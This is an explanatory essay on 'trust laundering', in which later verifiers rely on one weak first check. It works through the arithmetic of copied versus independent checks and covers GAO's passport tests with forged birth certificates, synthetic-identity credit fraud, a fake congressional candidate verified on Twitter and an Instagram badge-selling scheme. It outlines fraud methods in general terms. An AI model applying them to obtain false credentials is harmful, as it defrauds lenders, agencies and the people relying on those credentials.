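# Trust Laundering: How One Weak Credential Wins Acceptance by Other Verifiers, and What AI Agents Could Exploit

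## What trust laundering is, and why several checks can amount to one

Trust laundering means using one weak verifier's acceptance as evidence for the next verifier, and then the next, until nobody can see how weak the first check was. A verifier is any person, body or system that decides whether to accept a claim about who someone is or what an organisation is. When it accepts a claim, it issues a credential, such as a badge, a register entry, a certificate or an identity card. A relying party is anyone who acts on a credential that somebody else issued.

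Suppose Tom Barker wants to sell ship surveys but employs no surveyors. He fills in a form at a company register, whose clerks record what applicants send them and check little beyond the fee, and Barker Marine Surveys gets a company number. He gives the number to a trade website, which awards a "verified business" badge to any firm whose name and number match the register and whose owner answers an email. A harbour manager who needs a surveyor finds the firm there, sees the badge, looks up the company number and signs a contract. She believes she has checked the firm two ways, but nobody has asked whether Barker employs a surveyor. His next customer will be able to rely on the harbour contract as well. The root of the chain is the first check, on which all the later acceptances depend, and here it consisted of little more than taking a form and a fee.

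The phrase "trust laundering" is informal, but research on AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or code) has a similar formal concept. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a weakly supported claim that crosses a trusted boundary and is then treated as well supported, although no step in between added an observation or a validated rule of inference. In the paper's main example, a language model consults a second language model through a tool, and the software files the second model's opinion as if it were a reading from a database. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements. Its test also applies to badges and registers, where the test is whether anyone learned something new about the applicant at each step. The trade website learned that Barker reads his email, but the harbour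 manager learned only that the website had accepted him.

Passport officials know this problem from breeder documents, the basic papers, such as birth certificates, that people use to obtain stronger ones. Because modern passports are harder to forge than most birth certificates, a fraudster does better to get a real passport on false evidence. *Personal identification* (2025), a technical specification from the European standards body CEN, lists four ways to do this: using a counterfeit certificate, altering a genuine one, using another person's, or feeding false data to the office that issues them. Undercover investigators have obtained real passports this way. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) adds that the fraudster often needs to confuse, bribe or threaten only one office worker.

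Border figures fit this account. The European Commission's *Action plan to strengthen the European response to travel document fraud* (2016) reports that cases of fraudulently obtained genuine documents rose 76% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, while counterfeits fell 8%. The direction probably deserves more weight than the size, because this is a single year's change in a kind of fraud that the Commission calls very difficult to detect.

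### Why trust does not pass down the line

If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C, so "taller than" is a transitive relation. Trust is not transitive, though people often treat it as if it were. Christianson (2013) illustrates why with a story in *Living in an Impossible World*. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob sincerely recommends Carol because she has always done excellent work for him. But Carol does excellent work for Bob because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets an inferior deal. Bob was right to trust Carol with his car and Alice was right to think Bob honest, but Bob's evidence was about how Carol treats Bob.

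Trust is also about a particular subject. Christianson writes it as "A trusts B about X", and X can change from one link to the next. The trade website trusts the register about which company numbers exist, and the harbour manager trusts the website about whether a firm is fit to survey ships. Together, these give her no reason to trust the register about surveyors, because its clerks have never assessed them.

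Reliance, unlike justification, passes along the whole chain. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol, whether she knows it or not. So the harbour manager bears the risk of whatever the register's clerks let through, even though the manager's justification covers only the first link. An earlier paper, *Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997), objects that treating trust as transitive lets B add to A's trust assumptions without A's agreement, and sometimes without A's knowledge.

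A relying party can avoid this if the middle party provides its evidence along with its verdict. Christianson's example is a security certificate that Bob issues after Carol runs the tests. If the tests are public and Alice has the skill to rerun them, she doesn't need to trust either Bob or Carol. *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the design of digital credentials. Only the verifier can choose which starting point to assume true, and a verifier who lets someone else choose has handed over the decision. The decision stays with the verifier when the verifier can recheck the evidence, but a badge on a web page usually comes with no such evidence.

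### Four things a check can establish

The word "verified" leaves out what the verifier looked at. A check can establish any of these:

1. That an entity exists. There is a company with this number, or a child of this name was born on this day.
2. That the applicant controls an account or address. Someone answered the email, or signed with the right cryptographic key.
3. That the applicant is that entity, or has authority to act for it.
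4. That what the applicant says is true. The firm does employ surveyors.

No item on the list implies the one below it. A birth certificate is good evidence that somebody was born, but CEN notes that such certificates usually contain nothing linking them to the person holding them. *Dealing with customer documents*, the guidance for British passport staff, requires them to be satisfied that a document is genuine and, separately, that the applicant is more likely than not to be the holder of the identity on it.

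Cryptography gives very strong proof that someone controls a key, and that strength makes it easier to mistake for proof of something else. A valid signature on a digital diploma shows that the holder of a certain key signed it. EBSI's *Ecosystem of trusted issuers* (2026), an explainer from a European project for shared credential infrastructure, points out that the issuer may still have had no authority to award the diploma. The contents may also be false. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), which concerns records that AI agents pass between organisations, uses the phrase "evidence laundering" for a properly signed record from a compromised system. The signature helps to show where the record came from and whether anyone altered it later, but the system may have made up the event or left out inconvenient details before signing.

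Barker's case contains several of these slips. The register is the best possible authority on whether his company exists, because the entry creates the company, but it has no authority beyond that. (Christianson calls this jurisdiction, meaning that Bob's statement makes the thing so.) The website then confirmed that Barker controls an email address, and matched a name and number that anyone could have copied from a public register. Together, these checks show only that the company exists and that Barker controls the address. The badge makes it easy to take them as proof of identity, and the harbour manager went further and took identity as proof of competence. Each step is a fairly small stretch that busy people make every day.

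### Chains and circles

So far the verifiers have formed a chain, in which the website relied on the register and the manager relied on the website. Someone patient enough could trace it back to the form and the fee.

Circular corroboration is a different arrangement, in which several sources seem to confirm one another but all derive from the same claim. Suppose a business directory copies Barker's entry from the trade website, a local paper writes about him using the directory, and the website then adds the newspaper article to his profile. A manager who searches for the firm finds three sources that agree and appear independent, but all of them trace back to Barker.

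In a chain, the relying party may know that she has only one line of evidence, but she fails to check where it starts. In a circle, she counts one line of evidence as several. The two errors can also occur together. The harbour manager was relying on a chain when he checked the badge and then the company number, and he counted these as two checks even though the badge already rested on the number. Romanchuk and Bondar describe the same thing in software, where one AI agent makes a claim, a second agent built on the same kind of model agrees, and the system marks the claim "validated".

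To repair a chain, one asks what the first verifier actually checked. Repairing a circle means asking every source how it came to know, then checking whether the answers lead back to the same sources.

### Three checks, or one check three times

To calculate the size of the miscount, suppose there are 10,000 applicants, one in ten is fake, and each check passes 95% of the genuine applicants and 20% of the fakes. Below, checks are "independent" if a fake who passes one is no more likely than any other fake to pass the next.

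| Checks passed | Genuine applicants left | Fakes left | Share of accepted applicants who are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| One | 8,550 | 200 | 2.3% |
| Two, independent | 8,123 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Three, independent | 7,716 | 8 | 0.1% |
| One, then two that copy it | 8,550 | 200 | 2.3% |

An applicant in either of the last two rows can show three similar-looking approvals, but the chance that the applicant is fake is about 22 times higher when the second and third verifiers copied the first.

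The strength of a pass as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a pass is if the applicant is genuine than if the applicant is fake. For this check, the ratio is 95 divided by 20, or 4.75. Each independent pass multiplies the odds that the applicant is genuine by 4.75, so odds that start at 9 to 1 rise to about 43 to 1 after one pass and about 965 to 1 after three. A verifier who copies the first approval passes everyone who has it, genuine or fake, so a pass from that verifier has a likelihood ratio of 1. Any number of copied passes leaves the odds at about 43 to 1.

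The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked this out for a layperson who wonders whether to side with the larger number of experts. His first case is a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. He then shows that the copying needn't be complete. Suppose the second verifier accepts only 80% of the people the first accepted, but picks them without regard to whether they are genuine. The ratio is still 1. Goldman's term for this is a "non-discriminating reflector". For the second opinion to count, with X and Y the first and second verifiers' acceptances, this has to hold:

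$P(Y \mid X, \text{genuine}) > P(Y \mid X, \text{fake})$

Among the applicants whom the first verifier passed, the second must be more likely to pass the genuine ones than the fakes. Goldman sees two ways for that to happen. The second verifier can reach its view independently of the first, as another eyewitness would. Or it can test the first verifier's reasons, ready to reject them if they fail. A harbour manager who phoned a shipowner Barker claimed to have worked for would be checking independently, provided she found the number herself.

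It can be hard to tell whether a route bypasses the first check. For adults who apply for a first passport without reliable registration data, the Commission sensibly recommended interviews and a search for other signs that the person uses the claimed identity, such as electoral rolls or social security records. But if a clerk relied on the same doubtful birth certificate to add the person to the electoral roll, the roll only repeats the certificate's information and isn't independent evidence.

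Coady's *When experts disagree* argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. This objection doesn't affect the arithmetic above, which assumes that the copiers copy everything. Real verifiers may do a little better than that. If a bank studies ten registers and chooses to rely on the three best, its choice gives customers some information, even if the bank never examines an applicant. But that information is about the registers rather than the applicants, and it becomes outdated if a register's standards slip.

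### Fraudsters choose where to start

The 2.3% figure assumes that fake and genuine applicants turn up at the same first check. Fraudsters have every reason to shop around.

Suppose the trade website accepts entries from five registers. Four of them pass 20% of fakes and the fifth passes 60%. Genuine firms apply wherever they happen to be, and pass 95% of the time as before. An auditor who averaged the five registers would expect 28% of fakes to get through, which would make about 3.2% of badge holders fake. But if all the fakes go to the fifth register, 600 of them get through and 6.6% of badge holders are fake. Among firms approved by the fifth register, the share is about 26%, and a reader of the badge cannot tell which register approved the firm. Standards for identity proofing (establishing that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person claiming it) grade evidence by its strength,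 but a bare badge doesn't show a grade.

Even when no register is lax, a fraudster can gain by trying several. A fake with a 20% chance of getting into each of three independent registers has a 49% chance of getting into at least one. Independent checks protect the relying party when an applicant must pass all of them, but when one pass is enough, each additional register gives the fraudster another chance.

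In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) found evidence that a lax credential can attract the wrong people. He studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors, and applied the rule above that a seal should raise trust only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones do. He compared the holders of seals with safety data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up to sites and installed their downloads to see what junk mail or spyware followed. Edelman reported in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. The seal's likelihood ratio was therefore below 1, so a visitor who knew nothing else should have trusted a site slightly less for having it.

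Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and SiteAdvisor's tests did not exactly match TRUSTe's rules, under which a site could send hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Those figures describe how much work the process involved, not whether it turned away bad sites more often than good ones, which is what the likelihood ratio depends on. Edelman's result for BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, seems just as important. That seal did appear to have positive, if limited, value. So seals can work, and the problem with TRUSTe's was how easily bad sites could get it.

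According to Edelman, sites kept paying for a worthless seal because some visitors were slow to learn that they should ignore it. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, and less trustworthy applicants could later benefit from the reputation those companies had built.

### Why verifiers rely on one another anyway

Verifiers could address this by going back to the original source every time. EBSI's *Building trusted digital credentials through shared trust infrastructure* (2026) says an employer can do this for a single diploma by contacting the university, but that the method becomes far more difficult at scale. Each query takes time at both ends, and the applicant has to wait. Christianson's general point about trust also applies, that a person who refuses to make any trust assumptions avoids the risk by giving up the transaction.

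According to the European Commission, a 2016 regulation lets EU member states accept each other's birth and marriage certificates as authentic without an authentication stamp. Officials who doubt a certificate can query the issuing country through a shared messaging system. This takes little effort, but its reliability depends on how well officials judge when to be suspicious.

Going back to the source also reduces privacy. A landlord who asked the passport office about each new tenant would be telling it where each tenant was moving. *Bottom-up Trust Registry in Self Sovereign Identity* (2022) raises this objection to schemes in which a verifier contacts each issuer in turn, moving up the hierarchy. The issuers learn which services people use, and verification fails whenever one of the issuers is offline.

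CEN notes that a significant portion of the world's population cannot reliably prove its identity, and that these people depend on spoken statements and breeder documents when they register in another country. Others lose their papers or have them stolen, and *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* observes that governments therefore need some procedure that relies largely on a person's own word. Fraudsters use that procedure too, but closing it would shut out the honest people it exists for. Adding independent checks also shuts out honest people, though to a lesser extent. In the arithmetic above, one check turned away 450 of the 9,000 genuine applicants, and three independent checks turned away 1,284. Real refusals would not be random, because someone with no birth certificate fails every check that asks for one.

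## False birth certificates and invented borrowers

With a good enough forgery, one person can pass every check that asks for a birth certificate. In 2008 an undercover investigator for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, applied for four US passports under four names other than his own and got all four. GAO's *Department of State* (2009) describes the tests.

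The State Department issues US passports, but most first-time applicants hand their papers to someone else, such as a post office clerk. The clerk checks that the applicant matches the photo on an identity document and sends the file on. A State employee called a passport specialist then decides whether to issue the passport. GAO made its forgeries with equipment and software that anyone could buy, and its investigator took them to three post offices and one passport office run by State. He presented a counterfeit New York birth certificate each time. The other details varied:

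| Applied | Identity document | Whose Social Security number | Days until State issued the passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Counterfeit West Virginia driving licence | An invented adult | 8 |
| August 2008 | Genuine Washington, D.C. identity card | An invented adult | 0 |
| October 2008 | Counterfeit West Virginia driving licence | An invented five-year-old | 7 |
| December 2008 | Counterfeit Florida driving licence | A man who died in 1965 | 4 |

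The Social Security Administration (SSA) issues Social Security numbers for taxes and pensions, and American banks and government offices use them to tell people apart. GAO's tests used genuine numbers, even for invented people. In October, the investigator gave his age as 53 while using the child's number.

### How a false paper became a boarding pass

The August test is the clearest case of trust laundering because it involved an extra step. In July the investigator had used counterfeit documents to get a genuine identity card from the D.C. Department of Motor Vehicles. In August he took the card to State's regional passport office in Washington, along with the false birth certificate, two photographs, the fee and an electronic ticket for a flight to Germany. GAO chose this office because it usually served people within a day or two if they were about to travel abroad.

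One State employee checked each line of the form against the documents and gave him a queue number. At the window, a second employee checked that the papers were complete, took the birth certificate and payment, and had him swear an oath. State issued the passport the same day, and he collected it a few days later.

In January 2009 the investigator bought a ticket for a domestic flight in one of the four false names. He showed the matching passport at check-in, got a boarding pass and walked through security at a major airport, then left and cancelled the ticket. The passport was genuine and had his photo in it, so airport staff could not have discovered the false birth certificate by examining it.

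The D.C. card gave the investigator a similar advantage at the passport office. Checking with the issuer would expose a counterfeit licence but not this card, because it was genuine. To find the problem, an official would have to ask which documents the motor vehicle clerks had looked at. But the birth certificate was still a forgery, and a query to New York would have exposed it.

The staff instead compared the papers with one another. GAO's report describes one postal clerk as meticulous about it. But the same people had made all the papers, so the agreement between them was circular corroboration. If anything, a careful forger should do better on this comparison than an honest applicant, who may well have a misspelt name somewhere. State officials told GAO that many of the mismatches they got back from the SSA came from typing mistakes and other common errors.

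### The answers were in databases

State could already check Social Security numbers against the SSA's records. GAO's *Addressing Significant Vulnerabilities in the Department of State's Passport Issuance Process* (2009) reports that, according to State, the check hadn't helped because the specialists approved the applications without waiting for the result. Results took about a day at the time, so a passport issued on the day of application was almost certain to go out before the result came back.

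GAO had picked the man who died in 1965 from the Death Master File, a list of recorded deaths that the SSA makes available to the public. State's account of this failure is hard to follow. Officials described the lack of an automated check against death records as a long-standing weakness, but State also told GAO that its system had pulled any application with a death match out of normal processing since October 2008, before GAO got the passport that December.

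State had a better excuse for missing the false birth certificates. Its specialists lacked access to the state-level records that would have exposed them. Government Executive's *GAO sting shows passport fraud remains a problem* reports that more than 6,000 state and local jurisdictions issued birth certificates, with over 14,000 versions in circulation. No clerk could recognize them all by sight. Some federal agencies also restricted State's access to their records, citing privacy or State's not being a law enforcement agency.

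The SSA check also could not have covered everyone, because in about six months of 2008, State issued passports to 71,982 people who had supplied no Social Security number.

After the tests, State suspended the four specialists' authority to approve applications until they had more training, and stopped the post offices involved from accepting applications. It dropped its production targets for 2009 and for a while had supervisors review every decision. So it blamed the failure partly on haste, which seems right, since a quota gives a specialist a reason not to wait a day for a database check.

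### The 2010 repeat

GAO tried again in the first half of 2010 with seven passport applications, this time using counterfeit Florida birth certificates. Kutz (2010), who headed GAO's investigations unit, reported the results to a Senate subcommittee in his testimony, *State Department*. The State Department refused two applications and issued five passports. Three reached GAO, and the department recovered the other two from the mail.

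That is only slightly better than four out of four, because State recovered those two after realizing that GAO was testing it. A real fraudster would probably have received all five.

GAO had put many warning signs in the applications. A 62-year-old used a Social Security number that the SSA had issued in 2009. One applicant looked about ten years older in one photograph than in another, and gave a mailing address in California, a home address in West Virginia and a Washington telephone number. Another applicant's height was five feet ten on the application but six feet on his licence. One of the licences had a misspelt city name. All three passports that GAO received had a photograph of the same investigator.

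In both refusals, staff noticed that the applicant's details did not match the SSA's records, then asked Florida's Bureau of Vital Statistics about the birth certificate, which Florida's records showed was false. When the investigator called about one of these applications and heard that his birth year didn't match, he claimed, unsuccessfully, to be a victim of identity theft with a new number. Once State knew about the tests, it searched for the investigators' faces with facial recognition software and found the last two applications.

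By 2010, State had face-matching software and could get the records it needed, at least for Florida. But staff used these tools only on applications that already looked suspicious, and a good forgery doesn't look suspicious. All seven birth certificates were false in the same way, and a routine query to Florida would have caught all of them.

The State Department's head of passport services blamed human error and an overwhelming workload, Government Executive reported. The president of a union local for passport workers said the department had brought back its production quota in 2010. The new quota was lower than the old one, but staff now had more to do for each application.

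### What State changed

GAO suggested five corrective actions in 2009 and now lists all five as implemented. Since January 2013, State has been able to verify a Social Security number within seconds. It also gained access to driving licence records and to a system for checking birth certificates from 48 states and territories. Applications handled within 24 hours must wait for the SSA check unless one has already been done, and a supervisor or senior specialist must run extra database checks. State also set up its own programme of covert tests. These descriptions come largely from State officials, and GAO does not give the results of the covert tests, which would be the most useful thing to know.

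GAO's *Pervasive Passport Fraud Not Identified* (2014) compared about 28 million passports issued in fiscal years 2009 and 2010 with records of people who were dead, in prison or wanted. Only 181 went to someone whose name and Social Security number both belonged to a person listed as dead. GAO examined 15 of these cases. In one, the applicant was almost certainly an impostor, who applied in January 2009 as someone who had died the previous May. A traveller used that passport to fly in from Mexico. The State Department thought it could probably rule out fraud in nine of the 15.

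This is evidence that crude theft of dead people's identities was rare. It is much weaker evidence about the kind of fraud GAO itself had committed. An invented person never dies or goes to prison, so his passport would not turn up in any of those comparisons. GAO noted that it had not tried to find every type of passport fraud.

By the time of that report, State's system automatically sent each applicant's name, number and birth date to the SSA, and specialists also had face-matching results to consider. These checks would have caught the 53-year-old with a child's number. The death check was narrower, and usually flagged an applicant only if the name, number and birth date all matched those of a dead person. It also delayed a living applicant in GAO's sample, who waited more than a year for her passport because the death records included her by mistake.

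The workload has grown a good deal since then. GAO's *Passport Processing* (2025) describes application review as still mainly a paper process, in which specialists review documents and check applicants against databases. State began fiscal year 2021 with 1,232 specialists and received 14.3 million applications that year, about 11,600 per specialist. It issued a record 27.3 million passports in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Passport Services*.

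### Applying from home

In January 2026, first-time passport applicants still had to appear in person at one of more than 7,400 places, such as post offices and libraries (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In September, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised that Americans would be able to apply for a first passport entirely online from 2027, according to IANS's *First US passport to go fully online* (2026). A pilot for certain adults was due to open earlier, on 16 November, according to *New Online Passport Application Process for Newly Naturalized Cubans Starts Monday* (Sanchez, 2026). Dille (2026) reported in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants* that people would reach the pilot through America.gov, the federal government's AI chatbot.

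Newly naturalised citizens would be a sensible group to start with, because the federal government issued their proof of citizenship and the State Department would not have to deal with 6,000 birth registrars.

GAO's tests suggest that State might lose less than one would think if it stopped requiring people to apply in person. The clerks did establish that the man matched the photograph on his licence, but he had supplied the photograph, and comparing a face with a picture helps only if the picture comes from someone other than the applicant. Applying in person does limit how many false applications one person can make, because the applicant has to show up and can be in only one place at a time.

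Rubio had said in July that applicants would use a phone or computer camera and that the department would "verify the facial ID". Biometric Update's *US passport photo plan points to new layer of remote biometric verification* suggests this may mean comparing the new image with a photograph already in the applicant's passport record. That makes sense for a renewal, but a first-time applicant has no earlier passport photograph, so State would need a trustworthy picture from somewhere else. Rubio did not say where that picture would come from or how the system would tell a live person from a replayed or synthetic video.

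Other verifiers are relying on passports more directly. Since August 2025 people have been able to prove their identity to Login.gov, the sign-in service for federal websites, by photographing the data page of a passport, which Login.gov checks against State's records. This check should be very good at stopping counterfeit passports, but State had issued GAO's four itself, so they would presumably have passed until State revoked them.

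### Borrowers who do not exist

GAO's investigator needed a government clerk to accept his invented people. In American consumer credit, an invented person can get a first record by applying for a loan, even if the lender rejects the application.

Synthetic identity fraud means inventing a person, often by combining a real Social Security number with a made-up name and birth date, and borrowing in that person's name. A victim of ordinary identity theft eventually sees a strange bill and complains, but no real person receives an invented borrower's bills. The Social Security number may still belong to a child who discovers the problem years later.

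*Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (Federal Reserve, 2019) explains how fraudsters build a credit history for an invented person. Lenders decide whom to trust largely by consulting credit bureaus, companies that keep files on people's borrowing. When a fraudster first applies for credit in the invented person's name, the bureau has no file, and the lender usually refuses. But the lender's enquiry can itself lead the bureau to open a file, which the next lender will find. Eventually a lender grants a small line of credit, the fraudster makes the payments, and the bureau records them. After months or years, the fraudster borrows as much as possible and disappears.

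The first lender made the right decision, but it still helped the fraudster. A new credit file shows only that somebody applied using these details, so a later lender is wrong to treat it as evidence that the person exists.

The payments are a little different, because they really happened. A year of punctual repayment is decent evidence that whoever controls the account can repay small sums on time. It doesn't show much about whether they will repay a large one, because someone planning to vanish has the same reason to pay promptly as someone who isn't.

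In February 2013 federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people over a scheme with more than 7,000 false identities, tens of thousands of credit cards and at least $200 million in losses. According to the prosecutors, the group made up identities and credit profiles, gave credit bureaus false information about the invented people's creditworthiness, then borrowed heavily without repaying. It used more than 1,800 addresses to receive mail, and dozens of sham companies, some of which ran up charges on the cards through their own payment terminals. Several of the accused later pleaded guilty.

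The losses averaged about $30,000 per invented person. A single false borrower with an excellent record would have been profitable, but the group could repeat the process thousands of times because lenders relied on the bureaus. The bureaus in turn relied on whoever sent them information, including the fraudsters, who supplied favorable reports on their own invented borrowers.

Nobody knows precisely how much this kind of fraud costs in total. The Federal Reserve's 2019 paper cited an industry estimate that it cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016. Any such figure depends on guessing which defaulting borrowers were invented, because there is no victim to complain and a lender may well record the loss as an ordinary default.

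### Asking the Social Security Administration

Until June 2011, the SSA assigned Social Security numbers in a sequence that depended on place and time, so lenders could check roughly when and where a number had been issued. A 50-year-old with a recent number stood out. Numbers issued since then follow no such pattern, so a lender can learn little by looking at one.

In a 2018 banking law, Congress told the SSA to build a replacement, which became the electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification service, or eCBSV. The SSA opened it to a first group of users in 2020. With the customer's consent, a bank or a company working for it submits a name, a Social Security number and a date of birth. The SSA answers yes or no to whether the three match its records, and adds a warning if the records show that the person has died.

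This check uses the records of the body that issued the number, not the credit file. It should stop the most common sort of synthetic identity, which pairs a real number with a name that never belonged to it. A good payment history with ten lenders doesn't change the result. But the lender has to request the check, and one that is satisfied with the credit file may never do so.

A yes also doesn't rule out two kinds of fraud. Someone who has stolen a real person's name, number and birth date will get a match, because the service compares details and does not establish who entered them. The SSA's records can themselves contain a person who doesn't exist, such as GAO's invented five-year-old, who had a genuine number. The October 2008 application should have failed a match because the investigator was 48 years older than the child, but an application that used the child's recorded name and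 birth date would presumably have passed. The answer also omits the date the SSA issued the number, which was the best clue in the case of GAO's 62-year-old.

A "no" is also limited evidence, because a mismatch can result from a name change at marriage or a clerk's mistyped digit. In its 2014 review, GAO found 13,470 passports whose holders had given a dead person's Social Security number but not that person's name. From a random sample of 140, it concluded that these were likely data errors. A lender who refused every customer with a mismatch would turn away many real people, but accepting mismatches as probable typing errors would mean trusting the file again.

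## Social media badges: the invented candidate and the invented musicians

In early 2020, Twitter, now called X, gave its badge to a candidate for the US Congress whom a bored 17-year-old had made up. Twitter had relied on an online encyclopedia to decide which accounts belonged to real candidates. It could have checked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) register of federal candidates, which anyone can search online.

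### The candidate from Rhode Island

Twitter gave its badge, a blue checkmark, mostly to prominent accounts, such as those of journalists, politicians and companies, so that readers could tell them from impostors. Until December 2019, a candidate for Congress had to win a party primary to get one. Twitter then responded to criticism by making the badge available to anyone running in a primary for Congress or governor. It worked with Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of American politics, to find the candidates' accounts.

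Riley Walz, a high school student in upstate New York, wondered whether this would work for a person who didn't exist. *This Candidate Does Not Exist* (Walz, 2020) recounts how he invented Andrew Walz, a Republican running in Rhode Island's 1st district, over the Christmas holidays. The candidate's website took him about 20 minutes to make and the Twitter account five, according to CNN's *High School Student Creates Fake 2020 Congressional Candidate, Twitter Verifies The Account*. He got the candidate's face from a website that uses AI to generate pictures of non-existent people. He then filled in a short survey for Ballotpedia, whose staff built a profile from his answers.

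The profile went up within a week. Walz dates it to around 1 January, but Ballotpedia's *Andrew Walz*, the notice that replaced the profile, gives December. On 7 February Twitter emailed the candidate unprompted, offering to verify the account once it had a header photo. Walz added one, and the badge arrived on 9 February. The process took about six weeks, nearly all of it spent waiting.

Neither organisation asked for identification or looked for an FEC registration. Ballotpedia knew only that somebody had filled in its survey and said he was running, which may be enough for an encyclopedia. Its editor-in-chief, Geoff Pallay, told CNN that many real candidates start campaigning long before their state's filing deadline, so Ballotpedia listed "declared" candidates as well as those who had officially filed. But the list of candidates it sent Twitter every week didn't distinguish between the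 two. Twitter wanted help matching accounts to candidates, and it took a name on the list as proof that the candidate existed.

A Twitter spokesperson had recently described the worst case as verifying someone who wasn't really the candidate, and Twitter does seem to have been on guard against such impostors. Jannquell Peters, a real candidate in Georgia with a Ballotpedia profile, had been asking for a badge since December. Twitter told CNN it had delayed because her website linked to her campaign team's account rather than her own, and it verified her after CNN asked. Andrew Walz presumably had no such discrepancy, because one person had made both his website and his account. GAO's forged birth certificates and licences were likewise less likely to conflict with each other than an honest applicant's papers.

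By then Twitter had verified nearly 1,500 candidates under the new policy. Only one was a known fake, mostly because few people had tried to get a fake verified. Walz succeeded on his only attempt. He took care not to promote the account, which had ten followers when CNN wrote about it.

### What Ballotpedia changed

Walz took his story to reporters because he expected Twitter and Ballotpedia to quietly suspend the account and move on. Twitter suspended it and said little. Ballotpedia heard about the problem on 27 February 2020, removed the candidate from its database the next day and published an explanation of what had gone wrong. Pallay told CNN that Ballotpedia had "definitely made a mistake here".

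Ballotpedia's *FAQs regarding proof of official candidacy* sets out the new rule. Before a state's filing deadline, Ballotpedia treats people as official candidates only if they have registered with a federal or state campaign finance agency. After the deadline, they must appear on the election authority's list of candidates.

Under the new rule, the chain starts with a public filing instead of a survey. The filing is still largely the candidate's own statement, but Walz points out that it is illegal to file false information with the FEC, whereas he had faced no penalty for lying to an encyclopedia. The rule makes it a little harder for beginners to get a profile. Federal candidates don't have to register until they have raised or spent $5,000, so someone with a very small campaign must now register early or wait for the deadline.

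Ballotpedia also began to confirm the identity of people who answer its survey, normally from photo identification. According to its *How we verify Candidate Connection survey responses*, candidates without a smartphone can confirm their answers through their campaign's X account. This is a reasonable fallback for a survey, but it would become circular corroboration if X went back to choosing accounts from Ballotpedia's lists, since each would then rely on the other.

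### A surgeon becomes a DJ

Walz made no money from his invented candidate. In 2022, ProPublica's *Inside a Million-Dollar Instagram Verification Scheme*, by the reporters Silverman and Fortis, exposed a longer chain that somebody was running as a business.

Instagram, which Meta owns, gave its own blue badge free to accounts it considered authentic and notable. According to Meta's definition, quoted in Poynter's *I’ll take a little blue checkmark, please* (2022), the badge meant that an account was the authentic presence of a public figure, celebrity or brand. Meta had separate criteria for different fields, including music, and the operation used the music criteria as a template. It presented hundreds of paying clients as musicians, including jewellers, crypto entrepreneurs, models and two stars of an MTV reality show.

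A Toronto plastic surgeon became DJ Dr. 6ix, a house music producer. One of his songs had nearly 60,000 streams on Spotify, although it included 90 seconds of silence and credited a composer called "gbfred gtfrde". Another sounded the same as a song by a jeweller in Florida.

The operation put songs on streaming services, bought streams to make them look popular and paid for flattering articles on music websites. Google's software found the profiles and articles and generated an information panel that labeled the client a musical artist. Then the client's account went to Meta for review.

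| Who accepted the claim | What the acceptance rested on | What the next party could take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming services | Somebody had supplied songs under this name | This person is a working musician |
| Music websites | Somebody had paid for an article | Journalists find the musician worth covering |
| Google | The profiles and articles existed | Google recognises the person as a musician |
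| Meta | The account resembled a notable musician's | The account belongs to somebody important |

Clients typically paid $25,000, and sometimes more than $100,000, according to Adam Quinn, one of the two men accused of selling the badges. A person with direct knowledge of the operation said it spent about $1,500 per client and aimed to finish each job in 30 to 45 days. Meta removed more than 300 badges. At the usual price, those would have brought in about $7.5 million, which fits ProPublica's estimate that the scheme probably earned millions.

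Meta did turn down a Detroit mortgage broker whom the operation had promoted as DJ Rumor. But its reviewers apparently didn't listen to the songs, although listening would have taken a few minutes and needed no musical training. Even though the operation had supplied the recordings, playing them would have been a more independent check than anything in the table, because a reviewer could judge the songs directly.

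### The accused men's replies

ProPublica identified the man at the centre of the scheme as Dillon Shamoun, a 26-year-old aspiring DJ in Miami. He denied any involvement and said that Quinn, his former business partner, had run it and was framing him. He said he had more than 70 pages of evidence but could not share it because of nondisclosure agreements.

Quinn, an Instagram creator with more than two million followers, admitted working with Shamoun to sell verification and taking a share of the fees. He denied submitting any fake musicians to Meta and said Shamoun had handled the applications.

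On that point, the documents support Quinn's account. An agreement signed in June 2022 made Shamoun's company responsible for the client work, and domain records listed Shamoun as the owner of nearly 200 web addresses based on the names of people with dubious music profiles. Several former clients said he had sold them verification, and Meta's investigation confirmed that he had a key role. Quinn does admit selling badges, however. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta had banned both men from all its platforms. ProPublica reported that, within days of his ban, Shamoun offered a prospective client a badge at a reduced price of $15,000.

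### What a search panel is worth

Google's "knowledge panels" are information boxes that appear beside search results. Its software assembles them from pages it has already indexed. ProPublica sent Google the names of 173 people who were probably clients, and Google confirmed that close to 80% of them had panels labelling them as musicians. A spokesperson said these people met the criteria because they had profiles on Spotify and Apple Music and were the subjects of articles. She added that it wasn't Google's job to determine whether the artists were legitimate.

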